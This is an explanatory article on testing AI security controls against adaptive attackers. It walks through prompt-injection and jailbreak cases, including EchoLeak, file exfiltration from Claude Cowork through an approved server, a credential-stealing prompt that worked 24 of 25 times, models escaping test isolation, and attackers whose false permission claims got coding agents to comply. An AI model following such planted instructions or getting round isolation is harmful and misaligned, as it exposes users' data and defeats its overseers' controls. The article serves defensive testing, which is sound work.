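# Testing whether AI security controls hold up against attackers who adapt

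## Runtime controls, posture tools and adaptive attackers

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts how a text continues. Companies build LLMs into agents, systems in which the model can call tools, such as a mail client, a database or a web browser, to act on someone's behalf. An agent reads material from strangers while it holds the access rights of the person or firm it works for, so attackers who can get it to read their text may be able to use those rights.

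Organisations protect agents and other AI systems with two kinds of product. Runtime controls are safeguards that act while the system is running. Posture tools, sold as AI security posture management (AI-SPM), inventory an organisation's AI assets and report unsafe settings, permissions and components. Buyers of either want to know whether it catches real attacks. A list of the attacks it caught last month is only partial evidence, because attackers can study a defence and change what they send.

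### The path of a request

*Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a series of blog posts going back to 2022, often uses the example of a personal email assistant. Suppose the assistant's user asks it to find the latest message with a travel itinerary and forward the flight number to a partner. The application combines this request with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of the available tools, and passes the whole text to the model. The model produces a structured request called a tool call, here to search the mailbox. The application runs the search, adds the messages it finds to the text, and passes the longer text back to the model. The model produces another tool call, with a recipient and a body, and the application sends the email. The model then produces a short confirmation for the user.

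A guardrail is a runtime control that blocks or flags text it classifies as malicious. On this path it can screen the user's request, the retrieved messages or the final output. Microsoft's *Implement security for AI*, a training page for the firm's cloud platform, describes guardrails that evaluate both prompts and responses. Whether a guardrail also receives the retrieved messages depends on how the developer connected it, and one that screens only the user's request can't detect an attack in a retrieved message.

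An action control is a runtime control that limits what an agent can do, whatever text it has read. One example is a policy gate, which sits outside the model and allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules. It might refuse to send mail to any address outside the user's contacts. A sandbox confines the agent's programs and files to a sealed environment, a network filter restricts which servers it can reach, and human approval holds a call until a person agrees to it. The policy gate receives the proposed call and its arguments but need not receive the message that led to the call, and no wording in that message can change a fixed rule. But the gate will also allow any harmful call that its rules permit, such as one that sends the wrong attachment to an approved contact. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues,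 2026) classifies such gates as reference monitors, an old class of security mechanism. A reference monitor has to check every access, so a gate that covers the mail tool but not the browser falls short. It also has to resist tampering and stay small enough to verify.

A posture tool sits off the path altogether and reads cloud accounts, source code and packaged software. Microsoft's *AI security posture management*, for example, checks whether an AI service uses private network endpoints and whether its accounts rely on managed identities. It also looks for known vulnerabilities in the underlying software libraries. Such a tool could report that the email assistant exists and that its service is open to the internet, but it would have no record of this morning's messages.

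Vendors define AI security posture management (AI-SPM) differently. *Demystifying AI Security Posture Management*, a post on a Microsoft blog (chrisjeffreyuk, 2025), classes it as proactive security, separate from runtime protection, whereas CrowdStrike's *What is AI security posture management (AI-SPM)?* counts real-time detection of misuse among its components. A tester therefore has to go by what a product does. The tester also has to check which services it covers, because a posture tool reports only on those it can reach. The Microsoft post explains why the company's AI-SPM excludes Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and leaves it to other products, but Microsoft's training page *AI 104* lists Copilot Studio agents among the workloads that AI-SPM discovers.

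### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an AI system reads, in order to make the system act against its user or its operator (the organisation that runs the application). An injection is direct when it comes in the user's own turn and indirect when it arrives in outside content such as an email or a web page. In the itinerary example, a stranger could send the user a message that tells the assistant to pass confidential sales figures to an outside address. This requires no mistake by the user, who may never open the message.

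A jailbreak is an input a user writes to get a model to produce what its developer or operator forbids. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which a bad actor works against the user's intent. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the provider, though at worst it harms the victims of a crime the model helped with. A direct injection harms the operator, whose instructions the user has overridden. An indirect injection harms the user and the user's employer, who can lose private data, files or money.

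Jailbreaking and prompt injection can overlap. Willison points out that many chat applications keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so a user who overrides that prompt has used an injection to carry out a jailbreak. He still thinks the distinction matters to anyone buying a detector. A vendor may train a guardrail on jailbreaks and sell it as protection against prompt injection. Such a guardrail could block requests for dangerous recipes but allow a polite request to forward the sales figures. The second request looks harmless, and the user might well have typed it. It is an attack because of where it came from, which can't be determined from the wording alone.

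### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. Applications use the language SQL to query databases. If an application builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, the visitor can change the command by typing a fragment of SQL. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the command's structure before binding the input to it, so the database never treats the input as a command. Narisetty and colleagues find the same history behind buffer overflows (input that spills into a program's control memory) and cross-site scripting (input that a web page runs as code). In each case, engineers made more progress by changing the structure than by getting better at recognising bad inputs.

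Nobody has found an equivalent of parameterised queries for language models. A parser can separate code from data in SQL because SQL has a formal grammar, which English lacks. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all enter the model as one sequence, and "there is only ever 'next token'" (a token is a word or piece of a word). He doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

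Model developers do label the parts of that sequence, using tags to mark text as the user's words, a tool's result or the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to give each a different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activity. They then applied the classifier to text whose style didn't match its tag. In a short conversation with one open model, text tagged as the user's but written in the style of the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text. That is only one conversation, but the pattern recurred in other models. The measure also predicted real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose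 from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

So a boundary of sorts exists, but an outsider can imitate the trusted side. To David C, this makes the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In older software, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them, and programmers can repair it. If the confusion is built in, they have to limit what the deputy may do instead. He therefore puts more weight on fixed, non-LLM safeguards over actions than on keeping malicious text away from the model. His argument supports using action controls, but testers still have to find out whether a given control holds.

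### Static tests and adaptive attacks

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that a research paper can show that a defence fails with one working attack, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. In practice, the defender is at a further disadvantage because the attacker can probe an installed control for as long as patience and money last. This is why Willison calls 99% filtering "a failing grade" in security. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of a hundred would succeed is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, and an attacker who learns from failures should do better than that. The defender's one advantage is that probing leaves traces. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and advises operators to log failed tool calls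 and respond to them, which may expose an attack early.

A static test runs a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the control under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries something, observes how the particular control responds, and repeatedly revises the attempts that came closest to succeeding. Researchers often take a middle course, running a general-purpose attack program on a small computing budget without tailoring it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, whose own adaptive attacks got past twelve published defences, reject this approach as well as static testing.

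A single change of approach can overturn the result of a static test. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise a web page containing a standard injection, and most of the models leaked a secrets file in 0–2% of 100 attacks (one leaked it in 26%). When the researchers rewrote the same command in the style of a more trusted source, without revising the attack against any model, the rates rose to 56–70%. They explain this by saying that models learn to recognise known attacks, in which case a test that uses known attacks measures how well a model has learned them.

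The demand for adaptive testing is much older than language models. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Cryptographers adopted this rule and consider a system secure only if it withstands attackers who know its design and have ample computing power. Their formal definitions of security cover every possible attacker within stated computational limits.

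Machine learning researchers had to relearn the rule with image classifiers. They had found that tiny alterations to a picture, often invisible to a person, could make a classifier mislabel it, and they published many defences. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke ten schemes for detecting altered images, which were similar to today's guardrails, by designing the attack for each detector. A year later Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient, the signal that standard attack programs use to decide how to alter the pixels. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, but the usual way of finding them no longer worked. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one in part. One defence resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had dismissed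 a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Their own best attack left the classifier 32.8% accurate, while the stronger one reduced its accuracy to zero.

The other two defences both trained the classifier on attacked images, and Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below what the designers had claimed. Those claims were modest (the better defence still misclassified about half the images under attack), and both sets of designers had already tried strong attacks themselves. According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers continued to break defences up to 2020, often with variants of simple, known attacks, but research on language models then abandoned this kind of testing and went back to reusing fixed sets of old prompts. Algorithms that needed little computation broke image defences better than people could, but expert humans still routinely beat algorithms at attacking language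 models, so a serious test now needs people as well.

Whether an attack counts as adaptive depends on the exact control it targets. Athalye and colleagues require the attacker to start from a complete specification of the defence, and to start again from the new version after any change.

### Counting successes and failures

A scenario is one attacker goal in one setting, such as getting a particular email assistant to send out the sales figures, and a tester may make many attempts at it. The attack success rate is the share of either scenarios or attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, and the two rates can differ widely. If a tester makes a hundred attempts at each of ten scenarios, and succeeds once in each of five scenarios and never in the other five, the rate is 50% by scenario and 0.5% by attempt.

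A guardrail that blocks everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. The attack success rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate, which is the share of legitimate inputs or actions that a control wrongly blocks or flags. Posture tools need a different test because they don't process the attacker's text. The tester plants a known unsafe asset or setting and checks whether the tool reports it.

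### Three questions about a control

People who say a control "works" may mean that it is switched on, that it catches known attacks, or that it withstands someone trying to beat it. Each claim needs its own evidence. The seven image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke were running as designed and had passed their designers' tests.

| | Guardrail | Action control | Posture tool |
|---|---|---|---|
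| Is it switched on? | Send a harmless marker that it should flag through every channel the agent reads | Request a harmless call that the rules forbid | Compare the accounts it covers with the organisation's own records |
| Does it catch known attacks? | Run a static test alongside ordinary traffic | Replay known scenarios and check which actions went through | Plant common faults |
| Does it withstand someone trying to beat it? | Let attackers revise their text against this guardrail | Let attackers look for harm within the permitted calls, or for a route around the control | Plant faults where its coverage or its rules look thin |

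The checks in the upper rows take little effort to run and repeat, and a failure there can make an adaptive test unnecessary. If a guardrail misses published attacks, even an unskilled attacker can get past it.

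## Gaps that earlier testing had missed

Since the start of 2025, several companies and outside researchers have described attacks that got past the controls on widely used AI products. Most of those controls were running at the time, and some worked exactly as designed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, is especially informative because it lists risks the company missed in its own agents and explains how it fixed them. It is easy to name a test that would have exposed each gap in hindsight, but harder to judge whether a tester would have thought of it beforehand, and the answer varies from case to case.

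### Project settings that ran before consent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a developer's own computer, where it can use the files, the command line and the network. Developers often open code written by strangers, for instance to review a proposed change, so the program asks at startup whether they trust the folder. The question is a form of human approval, and nothing from the folder was supposed to run until the developer said yes.

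But Claude Code read the folder's settings, which could include commands to run automatically, before it displayed the question. A stranger who supplied the folder could therefore run code on the developer's machine before the developer answered. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws like this through its disclosure programme. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security firm Check Point describe flaws they found that let a malicious project run commands and steal the developer's credentials for Anthropic's service. According to the public vulnerability record at GCVE (2025), one of them came from a bug in the trust prompt, which Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.111.

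Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making the program ignore a project's settings until the user has accepted the prompt. Testing for this kind of flaw doesn't require a language model. The tester adds a harmless command to every settings file the program reads at startup, opens the folder, refuses to trust it, and looks for traces that any of the commands ran. A tester who checked only that the prompt appeared and that answering "no" had the right effect would have passed the faulty version, because the program used the settings before the user answered. This is easy to overlook if one thinks of the prompt as the start of the session. Anthropic now advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings like a request arriving from the internet.

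### Files sent to an approved destination

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. Its users often can't judge whether a command is safe, so Anthropic relied less on asking for their approval and more on isolating the agent. The first version ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. This kept out the monitoring software that companies install on their staff's computers. The agent could access only the folder the user had chosen, and a network filter limited its traffic to approved destinations. Those destinations had to include Anthropic's servers, because the product can't work without them.

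Those servers also accept file uploads from any customer. In the attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was an approved address. Anthropic said the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was stolen.

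An outside party reported this flaw to Anthropic. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which demonstrates the same attack, came out two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork. Anthropic lists the flaw among the risks it missed, whereas PromptArmor calls it a known and unresolved problem in the environment where Claude runs code. If PromptArmor is right, testers could have found the gap in Cowork by repeating an old attack on the new product.

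Anthropic says it used to think of the list as a filter on destinations but now thinks of it as a "capability grant", meaning that approving a server also approves every function the agent can reach there. It added a checkpoint inside the virtual machine that passes a request to Anthropic's servers only if the request carries that machine's own session token. The checkpoint has to be inside the virtual machine because the servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

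To test a filter's list of approved destinations, the tester lists what an outsider with an account could do at each one, such as store a file or post a message, and then tries to move a marked file into a second account. The more obvious test, requesting an unlisted address to see whether the filter blocks it, would have found nothing wrong.

### Harmful instructions from a deceived employee

In February 2026, Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which a researcher played the attacker. The researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt read like instructions for a routine task, but one step had the agent collect the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 trials of the prompt, the agent sent the credentials 24 times.

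This was a direct prompt injection. The model's defences look for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, so they had little to detect when the user supplied the instructions. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. Asking for approval would hardly have helped, since the deceived employee would have given it, and users soon stop reading approval prompts. Anthropic concludes that only controls that don't depend on intent could have stopped the attack, such as a network filter that blocks the upload or a file restriction that keeps the credentials out of the agent's reach.

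The account that reports the 96% success rate also gives much lower figures from a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. On that benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when they could make 100 adaptive attempts. These results are compatible with the 96% rate, which came from repeating one prompt in one scenario, perhaps on a different model, and doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed in general. But a buyer who had read only the benchmark result would have had no warning that a single prompt could succeed so often.

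This is the only one of the three gaps that Anthropic found with its own test, which worked because the researcher was free to attack the person as well as the software. Other testers can copy this test by letting the attacker write the user's request, planting a fake credential, and checking whether the credential leaves the machine. They should be careful where they keep the results. When Anthropic's staff discussed the working prompt in internal chat, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The staff added a unique marker to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

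### EchoLeak and a chain of controls

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an attack that could extract private information from Copilot with a single email. The victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When they asked Copilot about an everyday subject, it could retrieve the attacker's email along with the genuine material. Microsoft finished the patch in May and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

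The attack defeated three of Microsoft's controls. A guardrail screened incoming text for prompt injections, an output filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy allowed the page to load images only from approved addresses. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that the guardrail missed the email because its instructions seemed to be addressed to the recipient and never mentioned an AI system. The output filter missed some ways of writing a link. One of the approved addresses belonged to a Microsoft service that would pass a request on to any server, so the data left by the same kind of route as in the Cowork case.

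The researchers found this route after several attempts. Their first version worked only if the user clicked a link. They then tried an image, which a browser loads without a click, but the browser policy blocked it. They searched the approved addresses and found one that let the data out, though only if the user had accepted an invitation from the attacker. They kept looking until they found one that required nothing from the user. Unlike this adaptive attack, a static test that happened to include the blocked image would have recorded a success for the defence.

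Microsoft could have tested for EchoLeak's outcome, which was already known, even if the attack's route was new. Willison sees EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products, where planted instructions make the model put private data into a web address. Ravia presents it as the first attack of its kind on a major AI application and considers such an email inherently difficult to detect, though his company sold guardrails against these attacks and so had a commercial interest in presenting them as new. To check for the known outcome, testers would place a marked secret in a test mailbox, send emails from outside, ask Copilot ordinary questions, and watch an outside server for the marker. They would also have to keep revising the emails, since the early versions of the attack failed.

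Ravia believes that no setting available to Microsoft's customers could have prevented the attack, so a customer who ran this test could have found the gap but not closed it. He proposes that defenders look less at whether an email sounds malicious and more at whether text from outside the organisation is directing the model to information inside it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) likewise recommends access rules based on where content came from, along with continuous adversarial testing. Microsoft told the researchers that the flaw had affected no customers. In June 2026, however, the company disclosed another flaw through which an outsider could obtain information from Copilot (*M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026), so repairing the first chain evidently hadn't removed every way of getting data out of the product.

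### Isolation that nobody had verified

AI companies test their models' hacking skills in environments that are supposed to be sealed off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models got around the controls meant to isolate them, after staff had seen early signs but not understood them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes test environments that the company and its partner believed were offline, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

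In both cases people relied on isolation they hadn't verified. The basic test is to try to reach an outside server from inside the environment before each run. The tester should also try every shared service that has its own connection, such as one that downloads software packages.

### What attackers type

The cases so far come mostly from researchers, who may not attack systems the way criminals do. In August 2026, Talos, the threat intelligence group of network equipment maker Cisco, published an analysis of prompt logs from attackers' own computers. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had used coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and had accidentally exposed the logs online. Since the attackers were the users, these were jailbreaks, not prompt injections. Talos also uses "guardrails" broadly, to include a model's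 trained refusals.

Talos found that attackers usually got the model to comply by claiming to have permission, and it found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Some attackers said they owned the target, and others said they were taking part in a hacking contest or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, by the Google threat analyst Larsen, also mentions attackers who posed as students in a hacking contest. In a bulk email operation that Talos examined, the model at first called the plan close to phishing, but dropped the objection when the operator claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were his own users.

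A few attackers prepared more carefully. One wrote a claim of permission into the agent's persistent memory, so it applied to every later session without further argument. The operators of the Hephaestus toolkit divided each intrusion among more than a dozen agents and described the tasks in neutral language, so no single request looked like an attack. Talos found little or no sign that any guardrail had reacted.

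Models did sometimes refuse requests. In one case, a model refused to test the security of a company's systems without proof of authorisation. In another, the model resisted improving a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but it had already built the basic version. After repeated refusals, one attacker switched to an uncensored model and carried on.

Judging by these logs, test suites may give too much weight to exotic attacks. A suite consisting mainly of encoded text and elaborate role-play would certainly have missed the method that Talos saw most often, which was a plain claim of ownership. The prompt that Anthropic's researcher sent and the email in EchoLeak were also in ordinary language. Ingenious methods attract more attention, though. Infosecurity Magazine's article on the Talos findings, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple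 Sessions*, put task splitting in its headline and mentioned the claims of ownership further down.

The evidence supports adding plain claims of permission, tasks spread over several sessions and permissions stored in memory to a test suite, but it doesn't support removing the difficult attacks. Attackers who expose their own logs may be less careful than the rest, and careful attackers may use better methods. The logs also show what attackers did when simple claims were enough. Someone whose first request succeeds has no reason to try anything harder, but might well do so if a guardrail began to stop simple requests.

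Plain claims of permission also make false alarms harder to measure, because some of the claims are true. The same logs include a user who appeared to be a genuine bug bounty researcher, with written limits on what he could test and more than 40 findings. A criminal could have made the same claim of permission. A fair test therefore includes honest and dishonest users who make the same claim, and gives the system a way to check it, such as a link to the bounty scheme's rules.

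### What published cases leave out

Published cases show which gaps people found, but not how common those gaps are. Nobody knows how many similar products withstood the same attacks, or how many attackers succeeded without anyone noticing. Many of the cases come from Anthropic, which invites reports from outsiders and publishes its failures. A company that did neither would contribute no cases, so the number of Anthropic cases isn't evidence that its controls are worse than other companies'.

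The same problem affects the lessons people draw. Anthropic concludes that well-established components held up across its products while the ones it built itself failed, as the network filter did in Cowork. That seems plausible, since many attackers have spent years on the established components. But Anthropic had focused its security review of at least one product on the newer parts because it expected them to be weaker. Reviewers tend to find more flaws where they look harder, so the uneven review may explain some of the difference.

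A case is still useful as a test because one confirmed failure shows that a type of gap exists, and an organisation with a similar control can try the same attack on its own system. But it can't use these cases to estimate how likely it is to be attacked successfully.

### Four kinds of gap

| Gap | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption about trust | The control relies on a person or source that an attacker can deceive or imitate | The deceived employee; false claims of permission |
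| Path around the control | The harmful step avoids the control or takes a form it doesn't cover | Project settings that ran before the trust prompt; the links that Copilot's filter missed; the escape from OpenAI's test environment |
| Permitted action misused | The control examines the step and its rules allow it | Uploads to an attacker's account on Anthropic's servers; the approved Microsoft service that passed requests on |
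| Control absent or misconfigured | The control is missing, or its settings differ from what its owners believe | Anthropic's test environments with internet access |

To classify a failure, a tester can first confirm that the control was present and configured as its owners thought. If it was, the tester can check whether the harmful step passed through it. When the control examined the step and allowed it, the cause was either misplaced trust or a rule that permits too much. If the control would have refused the same request from a stranger, the mistake was about trust, and the repair is to verify the source or stop relying on it. Cowork's filter would have allowed the upload whoever had asked for it, so its rule had to be narrowed.

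EchoLeak appears in more than one row because the attackers needed a gap in each control along the way. The email that got past Microsoft's guardrail is the hardest part to classify. It fits best under misplaced trust, because the guardrail apparently treated instructions to a human reader as harmless to the model, but it also looks like an ordinary detection error, since the guardrail examined the text and misclassified it. Testers who investigate such an attack should record a separate gap for each control that failed. If they record only the incident as a whole, the owners may fix one control and leave the others unchanged.

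## Writing down what a control must withstand

A vendor's claim that "our guardrail works" can't be usefully tested without a threat model, which is a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. If an attack gets through, the vendor can reply that no real attacker would have written it or tried so many times. If "works" means that nothing ever gets through, a single email that gets through by luck refutes the claim, and the buyer learns very little. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim about defending an image classifier is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sets out five steps for evaluating safeguards against misuse, and the first is similarly to state the requirements that the safeguards should satisfy.

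### A helpdesk agent

Suppose an online shop runs a helpdesk agent that reads customer email, looks up orders and issues refunds. Refunds normally go back to the card that paid, but cards expire, so the agent can also send them to another account. The shop has two controls. A guardrail screens each email before the agent reads it, and a policy gate checks each refund against fixed rules, such as a maximum amount. The shop makes this claim:

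> An outsider who controls an email, knows the security controls and has 500 attempts per scenario can misdirect a refund in fewer than 5% of scenarios, while the controls block at most 0.5% of genuine emails.

A tester would need more detail than this before starting, so the shop writes a longer version.

| Choice | The shop's answer |
|---|---|
| Asset and harm | The shop's money; a refund reaches an account that doesn't belong to the customer who placed the order |
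| Channel | The subject, body and attachments of emails from outside |
| Knowledge | How both controls work, with their rules and settings, but no passwords or keys |
| Feedback | The agent's reply, the guardrail's verdict and score, and whether a refund went out |
| Budget | 500 emails per scenario from skilled testers using a current attack program, with a record of hours and money spent |
| Configuration | Named versions of the model, system prompt, guardrail and gate, with all their settings |
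| Pass mark | The attacker succeeds in fewer than 5% of scenarios |
| False alarms | The guardrail blocks at most 0.5% of genuine emails at the same settings |

### The harm and the channel

Narisetty and colleagues list two kinds of asset that an agent puts at risk: the integrity of its actions, such as payments, and the confidentiality of the data it can reach. The shop's claim covers only part of the first. It doesn't cover a customer who talks the agent into a refund he isn't owed, because that money goes to the right account. It also doesn't cover an email that gets the agent to reveal another customer's address. A rule about destination accounts would stop neither attack, so the shop needs a separate claim for each one it cares about.

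It is easy to define the channel too narrowly. Narisetty and colleagues treat almost everything an agent reads as untrusted, including tool results, stored memory and the output of other agents. The helpdesk agent reads order records, which may contain delivery notes that customers typed. An attacker could place a cheap order and put instructions in the delivery note. The claim as written omits this route, so the shop should either widen the claim or test the route separately.

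Carlini and colleagues ask attackers to stay within the defender's stated threat model. A tester who misdirects a refund with a stolen staff password has found something important, but hasn't refuted the shop's claim. This rule is fair to the defender, but it also lets a vendor pass by excluding the most likely attacks, so buyers should read the exclusions before the results.

### What the attacker knows and observes

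Researchers sort attackers by their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate how a change to the input text would affect the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box attackers into those who see the model's numerical scores and those who see only its final output. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also describes grey-box attackers, who have partial access, and no-box attackers, who have none. The shop rents its model from a company that keeps the parameters private, so it assumes an attacker has black-box access.

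An attacker can know how a control works without having its parameters. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' rule but allow a few secrets, provided the defender can easily replace them and the attacker can't extract them by sending queries. An access key qualifies, but the score at which the guardrail blocks an email probably doesn't, because an attacker who sends enough emails can estimate it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses much the same rule and withholds only secret credentials from the attacker.

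*PromptSleuth* (2025) assumes a much less informed attacker, a malicious customer who knows only the public interface and the refusal messages. This customer can send unlimited prompts and adapt to the replies, and so may soon learn more about the design. Knowing the design from the start can still help an attacker. Against one defence that relied on a hidden prompt, Nasr and colleagues' attack program succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with full details.

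Feedback determines how quickly an attacker can improve. An attacker who gets no reply has to guess, and one who gets a block notice learns only that the last attempt failed. A score shows whether an edit helped even when the guardrail still blocked the email. *JevBreak* (2026) examines models that return probabilities with their decisions, such as which team should handle a customer's complaint. An operator needs those probabilities to set a threshold, but an attacker can use them to tell whether the last change helped.

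The shop gives its testers the guardrail's scores, although it would never send them to a stranger. The guardrail's vendor sells the same product to anyone, so an attacker could buy a copy and read the scores in private. The shop would have a better case for withholding the scores if it had built its own guardrail and kept it off the market.

In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) show how to write these choices down. Their attacker can't read the model's parameters or the system prompt, and isn't told which defences are present. But it knows the user's current task, and after each attempt it learns whether the attack succeeded and sees a transcript of what the agent did. They call this setup deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely know so much and risk detection with every failure. They chose it to expose weaknesses that remain once a model resists standard attacks. They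 warn that their success rates don't estimate the risk in real use or set an upper limit on what other kinds of attacker could achieve.

### The budget and the attacker's skill

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) show in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* how much the number of attempts matters. Their attack program runs 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes as they revise an injection. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack against another copy of itself, the target withstood the attack in 87% of 100 scenarios when the attacker had 150 queries for each, and in 66% at the full budget of 320.

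The attacker's skill also mattered. When any of three weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon withstood every scenario at 150 queries. A claim about "500 attempts" is therefore incomplete without a description of who or what makes them, because a vendor could truthfully report 500 failed attempts by an attacker that was never likely to succeed.

The shop also has to define an attempt. It counts each email the agent or guardrail receives, including exact repeats, because the same email can get a different response the second time. Attempts also take different amounts of computing time. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that one attempt with their own program takes 0.6 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for three rival programs once they count training. They therefore compare the programs using equal amounts of processor time.

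*Fair ASR* (2026) counts an attacker's calls to the target separately from calls to the attacker's own models. This suits the shop, because a fraudster can practise on his own models unobserved, but the emails that reach the shop may expose him. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise treats a query limit as representing both the price of queries and the risk that repeated suspicious ones attract attention. It compares success rates only at equal budgets.

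### The configuration and the two limits

Results for the same model can look contradictory if the reader doesn't know the configuration. In Kurakin and colleagues' main experiment, the strongest attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 99% of scenarios. In another experiment in the paper, an attacker succeeded against it in 6 of 80 scenarios. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model in the first experiment and left them on in the second. But the second experiment also used a weaker attacker, a limit of 25 queries and different scenarios, so we can't tell from the two figures how much the defences helped.

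The shop should finalize its settings before the test, including the score at which the guardrail blocks an email. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which compares prompt injection detectors, fixes each detector's threshold in advance. It also states that its attacker receives no feedback and doesn't adapt, so readers know that its results cover only static attacks.

The 5% pass mark is a business decision. A shop that caps refunds at a modest sum can afford some losses, whereas a hospital would want a much lower limit for attacks that leak medical records. The pass mark is not a prediction of how many real attacks will succeed, because real attackers won't choose the same scenarios or make the same number of attempts. The test also needs enough scenarios to distinguish an attack success rate below 5% from one slightly above it.

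If the shop receives 2,000 genuine emails a day, a false alarm rate of 0.5% means ten customers a day get no answer. The tester has to measure the false alarm rate at the same settings used in the attack test. Otherwise a vendor could report attack results from a strict setting and false alarms from a lenient one. The sample should also include genuine emails that resemble attacks, such as an angry customer demanding a refund to a new card.

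*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares earlier defence proposals and benchmarks, and finds that most measured only some of a defence's side effects, which include wrongful refusals, worse performance and higher running costs. If a genuine customer forwards a message that contains planted instructions, blocking the whole email protects the shop's money but leaves the customer without a refund. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* requires the agent to finish the user's legitimate task even when it detects an injection.

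### Scoring by harm

Suppose the guardrail flags an email for review, but the agent pays the refund before anyone reads the flag. A test that counts alerts would record a success even though the money has gone. The same test would record a failure if the guardrail missed an email but the gate then refused the refund, which would lose the shop nothing. The shop wants to know how often it would lose money, so the tester should check where the refunds went in a test payment system. Missed alerts are still worth recording because they help explain losses.

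The definition of a successful attack has to be exact. Kurakin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the right tool with practically the right arguments. They gave partial credit to a call with one wrong number, as feedback to the attack program that it was getting close, but still scored the call as a failure. For the shop, a refund request that names a nonexistent account would likewise be close to success but count as a failure.

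Adding conditions to what counts as a successful attack can make success look rarer than it is. In many scenarios on one benchmark that Damianakis and Psounis used, an attack counts as successful only if the agent also hides what it did from the user. The shop shouldn't add that condition, because a refund sent to a thief is a loss even if the agent mentions it.

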